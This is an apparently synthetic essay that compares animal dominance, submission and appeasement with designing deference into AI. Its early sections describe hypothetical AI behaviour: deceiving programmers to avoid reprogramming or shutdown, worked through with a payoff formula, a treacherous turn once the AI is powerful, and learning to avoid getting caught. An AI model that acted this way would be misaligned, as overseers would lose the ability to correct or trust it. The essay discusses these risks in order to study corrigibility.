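# Submission, appeasement and obedience in animals and humans as precedents for engineered deference

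## What is engineered deference, and what would count as a precedent for it?

Deference means letting another's will or judgement override one's own. A dog that gives up a bone to a bigger dog defers, and so does a patient who takes her doctor's advice against her own inclination. Engineered deference would be a drive to let people overrule it, which designers write into an artificial intelligence before it has learned anything.

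In August 2025 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued for hardwiring objectives into AI systems as the equivalent of animal instincts. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* reported that he thought two were essential, submission to humans and empathy. He was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate in physics, who expected any attempt to keep machines permanently subservient to fail. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reported that Hinton wanted nurturing instincts instead, so that a cleverer being would let a weaker one lead it, as a mother does with her child. Both men took their model from animals. Whether animals or people have anything a designer could copy depends on how brains acquire their drives.

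### A brain in two parts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem in *Two subsystems* (2026), a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI. The learning subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch. Their outputs are useless noise early in life, and experience gradually tunes them. This subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is the rest, essentially the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and it contains circuits that genes specify. A mouse, for instance, has a brainstem detector for a dark shape expanding overhead, connected directly to the circuit for running away, so the mouse can flee from the first hawk it meets.

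The steering subsystem also sends out the reward signals from which the rest of the brain learns. Byrnes argues that squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, and that they learn different things largely because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a human's rewards social standing, among many other things. In his terms, an innate drive is a reward signal or reaction that exists before learning begins. Getting out of debt is a goal, not an innate drive, because no gene encodes debt.

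That gap between genes and concepts is a problem for any drive concerning other people. The genome cannot wire a reaction to the neurons that stand for "my supervisor", because which neurons those will be depends on what the individual learns. In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone gives the example of the shame of blundering in front of a scientist one admires, which comes largely from the steering subsystem even though that subsystem contains no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, make the connection. Each one learns to forecast a single steering signal from the current thought in the learning subsystem, so that innate reactions become linked to learned concepts. Marblestone finds the scheme promising, but says that neither its biology nor its algorithms are fully worked out.

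Anatomy gives the two-part picture some support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reviewed recent atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons by gene activity. The hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring deep regions contain the greatest variety of cell types, while the cortex and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few. One would expect this if the deep regions held many special-purpose circuits and the cortex held a general learner. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their framework, so their agreement is hardly independent, though the cell data don't depend on his ideas. Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), names as opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who would hold that the cortex has inborn modules of its own. The disagreement matters less for a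 study of deference, because both camps accept inborn motives.

### The reward function that somebody has to write

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can invent technologies and carry out long, complicated projects. A brain-like AGI would do this using the brain's learning principles, which Byrnes considers a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward and punishment. Such a program needs a reward function, the code that scores how well things are going. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes illustrates its influence with the board-game program AlphaZero, which receives +1 for a win and –1 for a loss. If the two signs were swapped, the same algorithm would become extremely good at losing.

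In an animal, innate drives do this job. In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would have to supply the drives themselves, and they could choose any they liked. Byrnes sorts these drives into three groups: those that general intelligence may require, such as curiosity; the other human drives, from guilt and loyalty to fear of spiders; and anything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. His table puts a drive to do whatever one's human supervisor wants in the third group. No human or animal has this drive, and nobody knows how to implement it. Narrower inborn drives to yield may still exist, and they may be useful.

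All this assumes that AGI will have such a design. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of general intelligence, but that forecast is contested, and Marblestone concedes that if it is wrong, the two-subsystem model has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes still thinks some of his warnings would apply to language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement learning.

### What corrigibility requires

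AI safety researchers call the disposition they want corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues' *Corrigibility* (2015) applies the word to an AI system that cooperates with whatever its creators regard as a corrective intervention, although rational agents have reason by default to resist. Because the creators judge what counts as corrective, the system has to go along even with corrections it considers mistaken. The paper sets four minimum requirements for corrigibility.

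1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Byrnes (2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, illustrates why a machine might resist reprogramming with an AI whose goal is to cure cancer. When its programmer opens her laptop to reprogram it, the AI gives a low score to letting her go ahead, because that makes a cure less likely, and a higher score to a plan to trick her. For this AI, survival is only a means to the cure, as it is for Byrnes's sick old novelist who refuses to die until the book is finished. LeCun's (2019) objection in *Don't Fear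 the Terminator*, that AI never needed to evolve and so never acquired a survival instinct, is therefore fair only about survival as an end in itself. The incentive to resist is limited, however, because it comes from preferences about how the world will be some way into the future, and Byrnes points out that an agent can have other preferences as well.

Soares and colleagues show in a small model how hard the incentive is to cancel. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its utility function (the formula by which it scores outcomes) pays it for its normal task if nobody presses the button, and pays a fixed amount c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose a deception would cost the agent χ in task value, leaving v, and would raise the chance that nobody presses the button by δ. If p is the chance of no press without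 the deception, the agent gains by deceiving whenever

δ(v − c) > pχ.

Suppose the task is worth 100 to the agent, shutdown is worth nothing, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. Honesty then has an expected value of 50. A deception that reduces the task's value by 10 but cuts the chance of a press to 10% has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81. Rewarding the agent more for shutting down can reverse the incentive. If shutdown is worth 200, honesty has an expected value of 150, but the agent can raise that to 189 by giving up 10 of the task's value to alarm its programmers, making a press 90% likely.

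The obvious repair is to balance the rewards so that the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues worked out a correction term that does this, and it removes any motive to give something up to change the odds of a press. However, the agent will then not give up even the smallest amount of reward to make the machines it builds obey the button. It also favours strange bets. Suppose a coin toss brings it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the coin has an expected value of 5, but building an arm that presses the button on tails has an expected value of 10, because the formula credits a press with whatever the agent expects when no press occurs. Soares and colleagues also consider penalties for deception inadequate, since an agent that still stands to gain from misleading people will search for methods that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They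 think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", and would rather have one that never acquires the incentive to resist.

### Four kinds of yielding

Everyday language blurs several behaviours that a designer has to distinguish. Submission is yielding to a rival in a conflict, as when a small dog drops its bone and backs away from a larger dog that growls, though it may want the bone as much as before. Appeasement is behaviour that lowers another's aggression towards oneself. A driver who has cut in raises a hand in apology, and the driver behind stops hooting, though the first driver has given up nothing. Obedience is doing what an authority tells one to do, as when a motorist pulls over at a police officer's signal. The nearest everyday example of corrigibility is perhaps a good learner in a car with dual controls, who lets the instructor brake, admits that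 she forgot to check the mirror, and mentions that the instructor's pedal feels slack.

Obedience and corrigibility are the pair most easily confused, and each can occur without the other. The discussion beneath *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) includes the case of an AI that follows instructions but gives earlier ones priority. It would carry out Monday's task faithfully, but if its owner told it on Tuesday to stop and accept new goals, it would resist because this conflicts with Monday's instruction. An AI that aimed to follow as many instructions as possible would also have a motive to resist shutdown, since it could not follow any more afterwards. Conversely, a system that openly refuses to forge a medical certificate, then lets its operator switch it off and retrain it, has disobeyed an order but met all four requirements of corrigibility.

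Other papers define corrigibility differently. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing that person, which makes obedience part of the definition. *Simplifying Corrigibility* requires only that a system not resist shutdown or a change of goals. The 2015 requirements have the advantage of not counting a record of following orders as evidence of accepting correction.

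### Five tests for a precedent

Many animal and human behaviours resemble the deference a designer wants if one looks only at the moment of yielding. Five questions help identify the differences that would matter in a system that may become more capable than its supervisor.

1. To whom does the subordinate defer? An AI should yield to its legitimate overseers. If its drive responds to whoever looks powerful, or to a badge or a tone of voice, anyone who can produce the cue can take control of it. The temptation to use a crude cue is real, because an innate drive has no ready-made concept of an overseer to work with.

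2. What does the subordinate yield? It might be a piece of food, a single action, a belief or a goal. Correcting an AI can mean changing its preferences, which is a much larger concession than letting somebody else go first.

3. Does the deference hold when the subordinate is stronger? At present a developer who dislikes what an AI is doing can turn it off, edit it and try again. Byrnes argues that this routine breaks down once an AI plans well enough to treat the programmers' intervention as one more obstacle to plan around. Deference that rests on the supervisor's power to punish would lapse at the same point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for such a lapse, when an AI cooperates only until it is powerful enough to stop, is a "treacherous turn".

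4. Does it hold when nobody is watching? A penalty for lying takes effect only when somebody detects the lie. As a training signal it is therefore the same as a penalty for getting caught, as Byrnes stresses in *Reward Function Design* (2025), and he expects an AI to learn the lesson about getting caught. The less a supervisor understands of the AI's work, the more lies go undetected. A weak subordinate can cheat in private and a strong one can defy in the open, so strength and secrecy need separate tests.

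5. Does it extend to correction and shutdown? An agent might give way on everything else and still defend its goals. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander in which aliens arrive, announce that they created humanity, and explain that people were meant to eat their children. They offer to insert the missing gene. People would understand their makers' intention perfectly well and would fight them.

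### For and against looking to biology

A precedent is worth looking for because a working example shows that a mechanism is possible. Human innate drives lead to compassion and respect for norms at least some of the time, which Byrnes takes as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power. Researchers should also be able to study the mechanism. Chen and Macosko recount that stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem of rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or even the experience of social isolation. Marblestone suggests comparing these circuits across related species that differ in their social instincts. If yielding has circuits of this sort, researchers could find out what triggers them and what they suppress. However, a precedent shows only that its own kind of yielding is possible. If animals turn out to yield only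 to stronger rivals, that would show that an inborn drive to yield to the strong is possible, but whether one to yield to the weak is possible would remain an open question.

Evolved deference may be a poor precedent for engineered deference because natural selection favours drives that help their bearer's genes to spread. It should therefore favour yielding when a fight would probably end badly, and defiance once the odds improve. A designer wants deference that serves the overseer and persists even when defiance would probably succeed. Hinton's analogy, in which people take the part of the baby, as Fortune (2025) described it, fits better in one respect, because the stronger party yields. But a mother who cares for her child is also spreading her own genes, and an AI shares no such interest with its makers. Evolved drives can also misfire when circumstances change. Chen and Macosko give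 the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length and now arrive out of step with plants that grow according to temperature.

Another objection is that designers can create drives that no animal has had, so failing to find a precedent in biology would not show that engineered deference is impossible. But because designers choose the drives, deference will not appear unless they build it in. Byrnes argues that intelligence does not depend on the usual social instincts, since high-functioning sociopaths reason and plan very capably without them, and he expects developers in a hurry to leave these instincts out. Marblestone is more hopeful about learning from the brain, but warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

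## Why does an animal give way to a rival?

Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian, was ten when he learned to tell the hens on a farm apart and began recording which pecked which. If hen A pecked hen B, B did not peck back. Some hens, which he called despots, could peck all the others, while the lowest hens were pecked by all the rest. He published these records in 1922, and his German word for the ranking, *Hackliste*, became "pecking order" in English.

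Biologists now call such a ranking a dominance hierarchy. Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022), in *The centennial of the pecking order*, use a definition that the biologist Drews proposed in 1993. By this definition, two animals have a dominance relationship when they clash repeatedly, the same one keeps winning, and the other yields by default instead of escalating. Dominance is therefore a relation between two animals, like being taller, and a hierarchy is the network of all such relationships in a group.

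To measure a hierarchy, researchers record who defeats whom. In a perfectly linear hierarchy, each animal defeats everyone below it. A group of three is transitive if A defeats B, B defeats C, and A also defeats C. Steepness is how sharply the chance of winning changes with rank. Observers never see some pairs interact, and these gaps distort many of the measures. *Universality out of order* (Holme, 2022) mentions that Schjelderup-Ebbe himself found cycles among his hens. Across species, however, hierarchies are consistently more transitive than expected by chance.

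Two animals seldom need to fight once they have settled which of them ranks higher. Matsumura and Kobayashi (1998), in *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals*, cite observations of Japanese macaques in which one animal consistently displaced the other in 611 of 630 pairs. Wild groups of these monkeys rarely clash openly while feeding, apparently because subordinates keep out of the way. Unsettled ranks can bring more conflict. *Social patterns underlying a new group formation in olive baboons* (2025) reports that female baboons were more aggressive when some of them were about to leave the group, and least aggressive once it had split.

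Disrupting a group does not always increase aggression. Van der Marel, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, removed single birds from captive groups of monk parakeets and later put them back. The targets of aggression changed, but the total amount stayed about the same. That total includes threats and displacements, so dangerous fights might still have become more common.

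### Hawks and doves

A peaceful order is good for the group, but that does not explain why the lowest-ranking animal puts up with it. An animal that fought without restraint might win more mates and leave more offspring, and its descendants would then replace the restrained animals. This is a problem for the view, held by ethologists such as Konrad Lorenz, that animals limit their aggression so as not to endanger the species.

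Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, looked for an advantage to the individual instead. They introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy. When almost every animal follows such a strategy, no rare alternative does better. They simulated thousands of contests on a computer. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, and each dangerous attack had a 10% chance of causing one. An animal that always attacked averaged −19.5 against another of the same kind. One that fled at the first attack averaged +19.5 against the same opponent, because it escaped injury and saved time, so all-out aggression was not stable. The most successful strategy was to begin harmlessly and hit back if attacked, though critics soon questioned the numbers behind that result.

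Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set out the payoffs of a simpler model, the hawk-dove game. People often credit the game to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, point out that it isn't there. The game's hawks and doves are members of one species that behave differently. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. The winner gains a resource worth V, and an injured animal loses C, both measured in expected offspring.

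Two evenly matched hawks each have a 50% chance of gaining V and a 50% chance of losing C, so each has an expected payoff of (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource, and the dove leaves unhurt but with nothing. Two doves compete by display, and each wins half the time. If V = 20 and C = 100, the payoffs to the animal named on the left are as follows.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
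|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −40 | V = 20 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 10 |

In a population of doves everyone averages 10, but a single hawk would get 20 from every contest, so hawks would spread. In a population of hawks everyone averages –40, and a single dove would do better with 0. The population settles where both do equally well. If h is the share of hawks, that happens when

h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2,

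which simplifies to h = V/C, or 0.2 in this example. Hawks and doves then both average 8. If the share of hawks fell to 10%, hawks would average 14 and doves 9, so hawks would become more common again. If it rose to 30%, hawks would average 2 and doves 7. The result is the same if every animal plays hawk in a fifth of its contests.

The stable average of 8 is lower than the 10 that a population of doves would enjoy, because two hawks meet in 4% of contests and one of them loses 100 through injury. That lowers the average by 2 per animal per contest. Natural selection limits fighting here but doesn't maximise any animal's welfare. It limits fighting only because the loss from injury (C) is greater than the value of the resource (V). If V were greater than C, hawks would take over completely.

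### Yielding to the stronger

So far the rivals have been equally strong. When they differ in strength and can both see the difference, an animal can follow what the lecture notes *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)* call the assessor strategy, playing hawk if it is stronger and dove if it is weaker. Two assessors never fight, because the weaker retreats. The stronger gets 20 and the weaker 0, so an animal that is the stronger in half its contests averages 10.

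This equals the average in a population of doves, but assessors are much harder to displace. Suppose the stronger animal always wins a fight. A hawk among assessors would gain 20 against each weaker rival and lose 100 against each stronger one, for an average of –40. A dove would share with weaker rivals and give way to stronger ones, for an average of 5, so neither could spread. Submission therefore benefits the animal that submits, and explaining it doesn't require a benefit to the group.

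The same reasoning predicts when submission should end. Suppose a subordinate is considering a challenge to a dominant that will certainly fight back, and let q be the subordinate's chance of winning. Yielding brings 0. Fighting brings V with probability q and costs C with probability 1 − q, so a challenge pays only if

qV > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(V + C).

With V = 20 and C = 100, the threshold is 100/120, or about 0.83. A subordinate with a 30% chance of winning can expect 6 − 70 = −64 from a fight, so it should yield. If it grows, or the dominant ages, until its chance is 90%, it can expect 18 − 10 = 8, so it should attack. The animal follows the same rule in both cases, so it can switch from yielding to attacking without any change of character.

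A subordinate gains by starting a fight only if its chance of winning is well above one half. If it would win 60% of fights, it still loses an average of 28 units of payoff by starting one, because the loss from an injury is five times the value of the resource. Matsumura and Kobayashi use this to explain why an ageing dominant can keep its rank for a while after it has become the weaker of the two. They conclude that a reversal is inevitable if the dominant becomes much weaker. The reversal may come early if the dominant follows the assessor strategy, because it would then back down as soon as it was the weaker animal.

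Submission of this kind can therefore survive when the subordinate is modestly stronger than the dominant, but not when it is much stronger. It also depends on how much harm the dominant can inflict. If the harm from losing fell from 100 to 5, a 20% chance of victory would be enough to justify a challenge. Dominants in some species keep that harm high by punishing or evicting subordinates.

### How animals judge their chances

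Instead of calculating q, an animal can use a cue that correlates with fighting ability, such as body size. When a strange ram joins a group of Dall sheep, its rank depends partly on the size of its horns, and only rams of about equal size fight. Funnel-web spiders contest a web by shaking it, which reveals their weights, and the lighter spider retreats. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, reports that gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner. The opponent responds to the vibration, even though the lead presumably doesn't make the weighted spider a better fighter.

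Many animals display before they fight. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither has withdrawn. A roar is good evidence of size or strength because a weak stag cannot produce a strong one's roar, or would lose more than it gained by doing so. Other features, such as a mane, may make an animal look bigger without making it any stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker calculated that such bluffs should spread if rivals cannot detect them, but selection then also favours animals that can. Where fights are very dangerous, bluffing can persist even though detection is possible, because challenging a bluffer may lead to a fight.

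An animal can also learn during a fight whether it is likely to win. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a butting match in which winning added 10 to a ram's score and losing successive rounds subtracted 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16. If the stronger ram won 95% of rounds, the best strategy was to give up after losing the first, since a ram that lost it would almost certainly lose the next. If the stronger ram won only 70%, rams did best to continue until they had lost the third. Between equally strong rams, losing a round did not help predict the next, and the stable outcome was a mixture in which 28% gave up after one round and 72% after four.

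An animal may give way because it has weighed its rival's strength against its own, which biologists call mutual assessment, or because it has reached the limit of the damage or fatigue it will tolerate, which they call self-assessment. *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate* explains that observers struggle to tell the two apart in physical fights. Displays without contact make better evidence because they wear the contestants down less. The distinction matters for deference, since an animal that stops only because it has reached its own limit is not deferring to any particular rival.

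In many species, a defeat also makes an animal more likely to lose its next contest, even against a stranger. This is called the loser effect. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, simulated animals that learned to be aggressive or submissive towards others from rewards and penalties, which depended on relative fighting ability. Traits such as learning speed evolved in the model, while each animal learned from experience whom to yield to. This split between what evolves and what is learned resembles Byrnes's two-part brain. If real animals work this way, a designer looking for an inborn instruction to submit to particular individuals may find only an inborn way of learning whom to submit to.

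Animals also learn by watching. Strauss and colleagues report that groups form more linear hierarchies when their members can observe one another's contests. Strength alone explains rank poorly. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, examined small groups of hens and cichlid fish and concluded that differences between individuals do not adequately explain the hierarchies they form. Schjelderup-Ebbe had already written that "momentary courage or luck" was often decisive among his hens.

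In an experiment by van der Marel and colleagues, none of the parakeets removed from their group regained its former rank on its return. Birds that had mostly directed aggression at others now mostly received it. Their size and strength had presumably changed little, but the rest of the group had reorganised without them. These were captive birds of a species whose groups often split and merge, so other animals may remember an absent superior for longer.

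### Contests settled by convention

A contest can be settled by a difference that has nothing to do with strength. Suppose two equally strong animals both follow the rule "fight if you were here first, otherwise retreat". They never fight, and an animal that is the first to arrive half the time gets an average payoff of 10. An intruder that broke the rule would have to fight the owner, with an expected payoff of –40. Neither animal gains by breaking the rule alone, so the rule is stable.

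The opposite rule, in which owners leave and intruders take over, can be stable too. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, remark that the rule could equally be that the contestant facing the sun retreats. But such conventions work only when the rivals' strengths are not too unequal. With V = 20 and C = 100, either animal can be the one to yield as long as each has between a 17% and an 83% chance of winning a fight. Outside that range, only the weaker animal will yield.

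Maynard Smith and Parker describe two experiments. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally leaves when the occupant challenges him. The biologist Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark on the other days. When he released both on the same day after two weeks, they fought a long and damaging battle, as one would expect if each behaved as the owner. Hans Kummer gave a male hamadryas baboon 15 minutes alone with an unfamiliar female while another male watched. The second male then avoided conflict and left her to the first. When Kummer later reversed their roles with a different female, the male that had kept the first female held back, so a fixed difference in strength between the two baboons cannot explain both outcomes.

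Maynard Smith maintained that ownership would settle contests even when owners were no stronger than their rivals and valued the territory no more. Later work has cast doubt on this. In an early experiment on speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight, the male that had most recently taken possession always won. Leimar and McNamara note that later field observations contradicted that result, since a male that had left briefly usually recaptured his patch from the newcomer. They think owners generally win because they are stronger or value the territory more. Kokko and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found them inconclusive, because many could not separate an animal's willingness to fight from the outcome of the fight. Their own model showed that at least partial respect for owners can evolve among equally strong animals that start out fighting over everything.

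Conventions are the more promising precedent for a designer, because they can lead a stronger animal to yield to a weaker one. But the weaker animal must still be ready to fight, because an owner that never defended its territory would lose it to the first intruder that ignored the convention.

### Where the model breaks down

The hawk-dove game treats V and C as fixed. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argues that they depend on how the rest of the population behaves. C measures how much worse off an animal is if it fights and loses than if it retreats. If only territory owners breed, territories last for years and vacancies are rare, an intruder that always retreats will leave almost no offspring, so it has little to lose even by dying. As C approaches zero, so does the threshold for a challenge. Grafen calls this the desperado effect, in which a very weak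 animal may attack because it has almost no chance of breeding if it submits.

Animals do fight to the death where losers have no prospects. Newly emerged honeybee queens kill one another because at most one can inherit the colony. Deference to age is more stable, since a young animal that gives way now can expect others to give way to it later if it survives. Female chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania appear to wait their turn like this. *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status* reports that successful challenges among them are rare, whereas males gain and lose rank throughout their lives.

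The game also has only two players, but many animals have allies. Female rhesus macaques help their relatives in fights, especially close ones, and this support allows daughters to inherit their mothers' rank, so whole families outrank other families. Spotted hyenas have a similar system. In both species the younger of two sisters typically ranks above the elder, which would be odd if strength alone decided rank. For these animals, q should therefore be the chance of defeating a rival and everyone who would help her.

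Inherited rank can outlast the support that created it. *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales* (2026) reports that laboratory-reared rhesus infants learned their relative ranks within eight months of living with their mothers, and that these ranks typically remained stable after separation. Allies can also overturn a hierarchy, because several animals that would each lose to a dominant alone may defeat it together. In one free-ranging group of rhesus macaques, middle-ranking males formed what observers called "revolutionary" coalitions and drove out the top-ranking male.

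## What do appeasement displays do to the animal that receives them?

An animal that loses a fight can end it by running away. Running away is harder for an animal that depends on its group for food or protection, because it will soon meet the winner again. Many social animals stay and signal instead. A beaten dog crouches with its tail between its legs, and a pigtailed macaque silently draws back its lips and bares its teeth. Since the 1960s biologists have disagreed about what such displays do to the animal that sees them.

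### How a retreat becomes a signal

In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Charles Darwin observed that some displays use the opposite postures and movements to others. A hostile dog walks stiffly upright with its tail raised and its hair on end. If it then recognises the stranger as its master, it sinks down, its hair lies flat, and its lowered tail wags. Darwin called this the principle of antithesis and thought the opposite movements had no use of their own. Later biologists found a use for them, since a rival is unlikely to mistake a crouch for a threat. The chapter on dogs, wolves and foxes in *How Animals Communicate* illustrates the principle with the upright threat and the submissive crouch.

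Antithesis explains the shape of a display but not where the movements came from. Ritualisation is the evolution of a signal from a movement that once served another purpose. Suppose losing animals tend to turn aside just before they flee. A winner that reacts to the turn can stop fighting sooner, which saves effort and reduces risk. Losers then benefit from turning aside earlier and more obviously, and in time they may do it without fleeing.

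Silva, Gauy and colleagues (2026), in *Body tactile stimulation intensifies appeasement behavior in a cichlid fish*, distinguish fleeing, which protects a fish directly and informs its rival only as a by-product, from the darkening of the bars on its body, which serves mainly to communicate. Some displays fall between these two. A dog that raises a forepaw may be starting to roll over, and the pale fur on its chest and belly makes the display easier to see.

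The other source of appeasement displays is infant behavior. The Swedish Museum of Natural History's guide *dominance and submission* explains that wolf cubs lick the corner of an adult's mouth or nibble its nose, and the adult regurgitates half-digested food. Grown wolves similarly lick and nuzzle the muzzles of their superiors. *How Animals Communicate* traces several other adult postures to cubs, including a twist of the body that presents the groin, and observes that all of them bring animals closer together or keep them close. Adults that behave like cubs may benefit from a tolerance that evolved for cubs.

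### The wolf that could not bite

The best-known claim about the receiver, from Lorenz's *King Solomon's Ring*, is that the display inhibits it from biting. At Whipsnade Zoo in England, Lorenz watched an old timber wolf drive a younger one back against a fence. When the younger wolf stumbled, the fight stopped. The younger wolf held its head away and exposed the bend of its neck, while the older one stood growling with its teeth an inch from the jugular vein. In Lorenz's words, the victor "would like to, but he just cannot" bite. The older wolf snapped at the air and moved as if shaking something to death. The inhibition lasted only as long as the posture did, and a loser that relaxed too early was attacked again. The loser usually escaped when the winner went off to mark the nearest post with urine.

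Lorenz believed that submissive postures in social animals generally work by exposing the spot at which a killer would aim. A jackdaw bends forward and shows the nape of its neck. A beaten turkey lies down with its neck stretched along the ground, and the winner walks round it without pecking. But when a turkey submits to a peacock during a fight in captivity, the peacock goes on pecking and kicking, and the blows keep the turkey in its posture when it could get up and run. If Lorenz was right, the posture protects the loser only if it triggers a reaction in the victor that stops the attack.

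Lorenz explained the inhibition by the needs of the species. He argued that wolves and ravens can kill with one strike, so they would have wiped themselves out without restraint, while doves and roe deer can manage without it because the loser normally has room to flee. Maynard Smith and Price set out to replace this kind of reasoning. Individual advantage can easily explain the inhibition too, since a wolf that has already won gains little more by biting, and a cornered opponent may bite back.

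The same explanation might also account for the Whipsnade scene, because a victor with nothing left to win might stop attacking regardless of the loser's posture. Lorenz's best evidence against this is his observation that the attack resumed whenever the loser moved. But he did not compare losers that offered their necks with similar losers that did not.

### Schenkel's objection

Rudolf Schenkel, a Swiss zoologist who had studied captive wolves since before the Second World War, argued in a 1967 paper on submission in wolves and dogs that Lorenz had mistaken the superior wolf for the inferior one. In Schenkel's experience, the superior wolf turns its head aside and exposes its neck, while the inferior wolf stands with its muzzle close by, snapping and growling, but does not dare to bite. On this account, the inferior wolf does restrain itself, but fear of the consequences is enough to explain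 why.

*How Animals Communicate* follows Schenkel in listing a turned head as a way for a high-ranking wolf to "dare" a subordinate to attack, but also lists it as a sign of submission. An observer therefore cannot tell from the posture alone which wolf has won. Lorenz had other grounds for his reading, since he had watched the older wolf force the younger one backwards. That may settle who was winning at Whipsnade, but one fight cannot establish a general rule about exposed throats.

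Schenkel replaced the rule with two kinds of submission and traced both to cub behavior. In active submission, a wolf approaches its superior in a crouch, with its ears back and its low tail wagging, and licks or nuzzles the superior's muzzle as a cub does when it begs. It may do this without having been threatened. In passive submission, typically when a superior comes up to inspect it, a wolf lies on its side or back and exposes its belly, sometimes urinating a little, much as a cub lies while its mother licks it clean.

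Schenkel saw both forms of submission as bids for friendly contact, which succeed only if the superior is in a tolerant mood. Otherwise, the inferior has to run or defend itself. The comparison with cubs fits wild wolves especially well, because most wild packs are families and the wolves that receive active submission are usually the parents of those that offer it. Some biologists now regard active submission as mainly an expression of affection.

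Other observations make the postures hard to interpret. An alpha wolf may present its own groin to get a subordinate to groom it. Norman (2014), in *Down But Not Out*, doubts that rolling onto the back signals submission in domestic dogs at all, and studied it as a behaviour that helps dogs play. Lorenz restated his view in a later book, published in English in 1966, the year before Schenkel's paper. A review of that book, *On Aggression* (1967), summarises him as saying that the most bloodthirsty predators have the most reliable inhibitions against killing. Schenkel's account fits these varied observations better than Lorenz's, because the outcome in it depends on how the two animals get on as well as on the posture.

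### A display without a threat

Pigtailed macaques, monkeys from South-East Asia, allow a closer test because subordinates silently bare their teeth both when a dominant threatens them and when it walks past. For *Context modulates signal meaning in primate communication*, Flack and de Waal (2007) watched 48 mature members of a captive group for 156 hours. They recorded 403 displays in response to threats or attacks and 1,218 in peaceful encounters. The signal probably evolved in fights but was three times as common outside them, as one would expect of a ritualised movement.

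Within each pair, the same monkey almost always gives the display. Flack (2012), in *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, puts the consistency of direction at 99.7% in peaceful settings and 96.6% in fights. On this index, 100% means only one member of each pair ever signals, and 0% means both signal equally often. A score of 96.6% therefore means that about 98% of the displays went in the usual direction.

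Flack and de Waal then compared how each monkey got on with three sets of unrelated partners. It had exchanged at least one peaceful display with the first set, displays only during conflicts with the second, and none with the third. The figures are average frequencies per partner over the study.

| | Peaceful display | Display only in conflict | No display |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fights** | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.56 |
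| **Grooming** | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| **Times seen close together** | 2.67 | 2.76 | 1.94 |

Pairs that signalled only in conflicts fought more than twice as often as pairs that signalled in peace, and groomed about a third as much. Both kinds of pair spent just as much time near each other, so time together does not explain the difference. Temperament is also an unlikely explanation, because the comparison is between the same monkey's relationships with different partners. The pairs that signalled in peace also made up more readily after fights, but only when Flack and de Waal excluded the adolescent males, whose behaviour was erratic.

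In their explanation, a monkey that bares its teeth under attack may be conceding only that fight. When nobody is threatening it, there is no fight to concede, so the display gives the dominant better evidence that it accepts the lower rank in general. A dominant that is sure of this has less need to test its position by picking fights, and the subordinate can groom it without much fear of being bitten.

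The display also predicts a pair's future relationship better than any single fight does. Over four months, Flack found that the direction of signalling reversed in only two of 704 pairs, while fight outcomes changed 292 times among 761 pairs. A dominant monkey may lose once because it is tired or its opponent has help, but a subordinate does not stop signalling after one lucky win.

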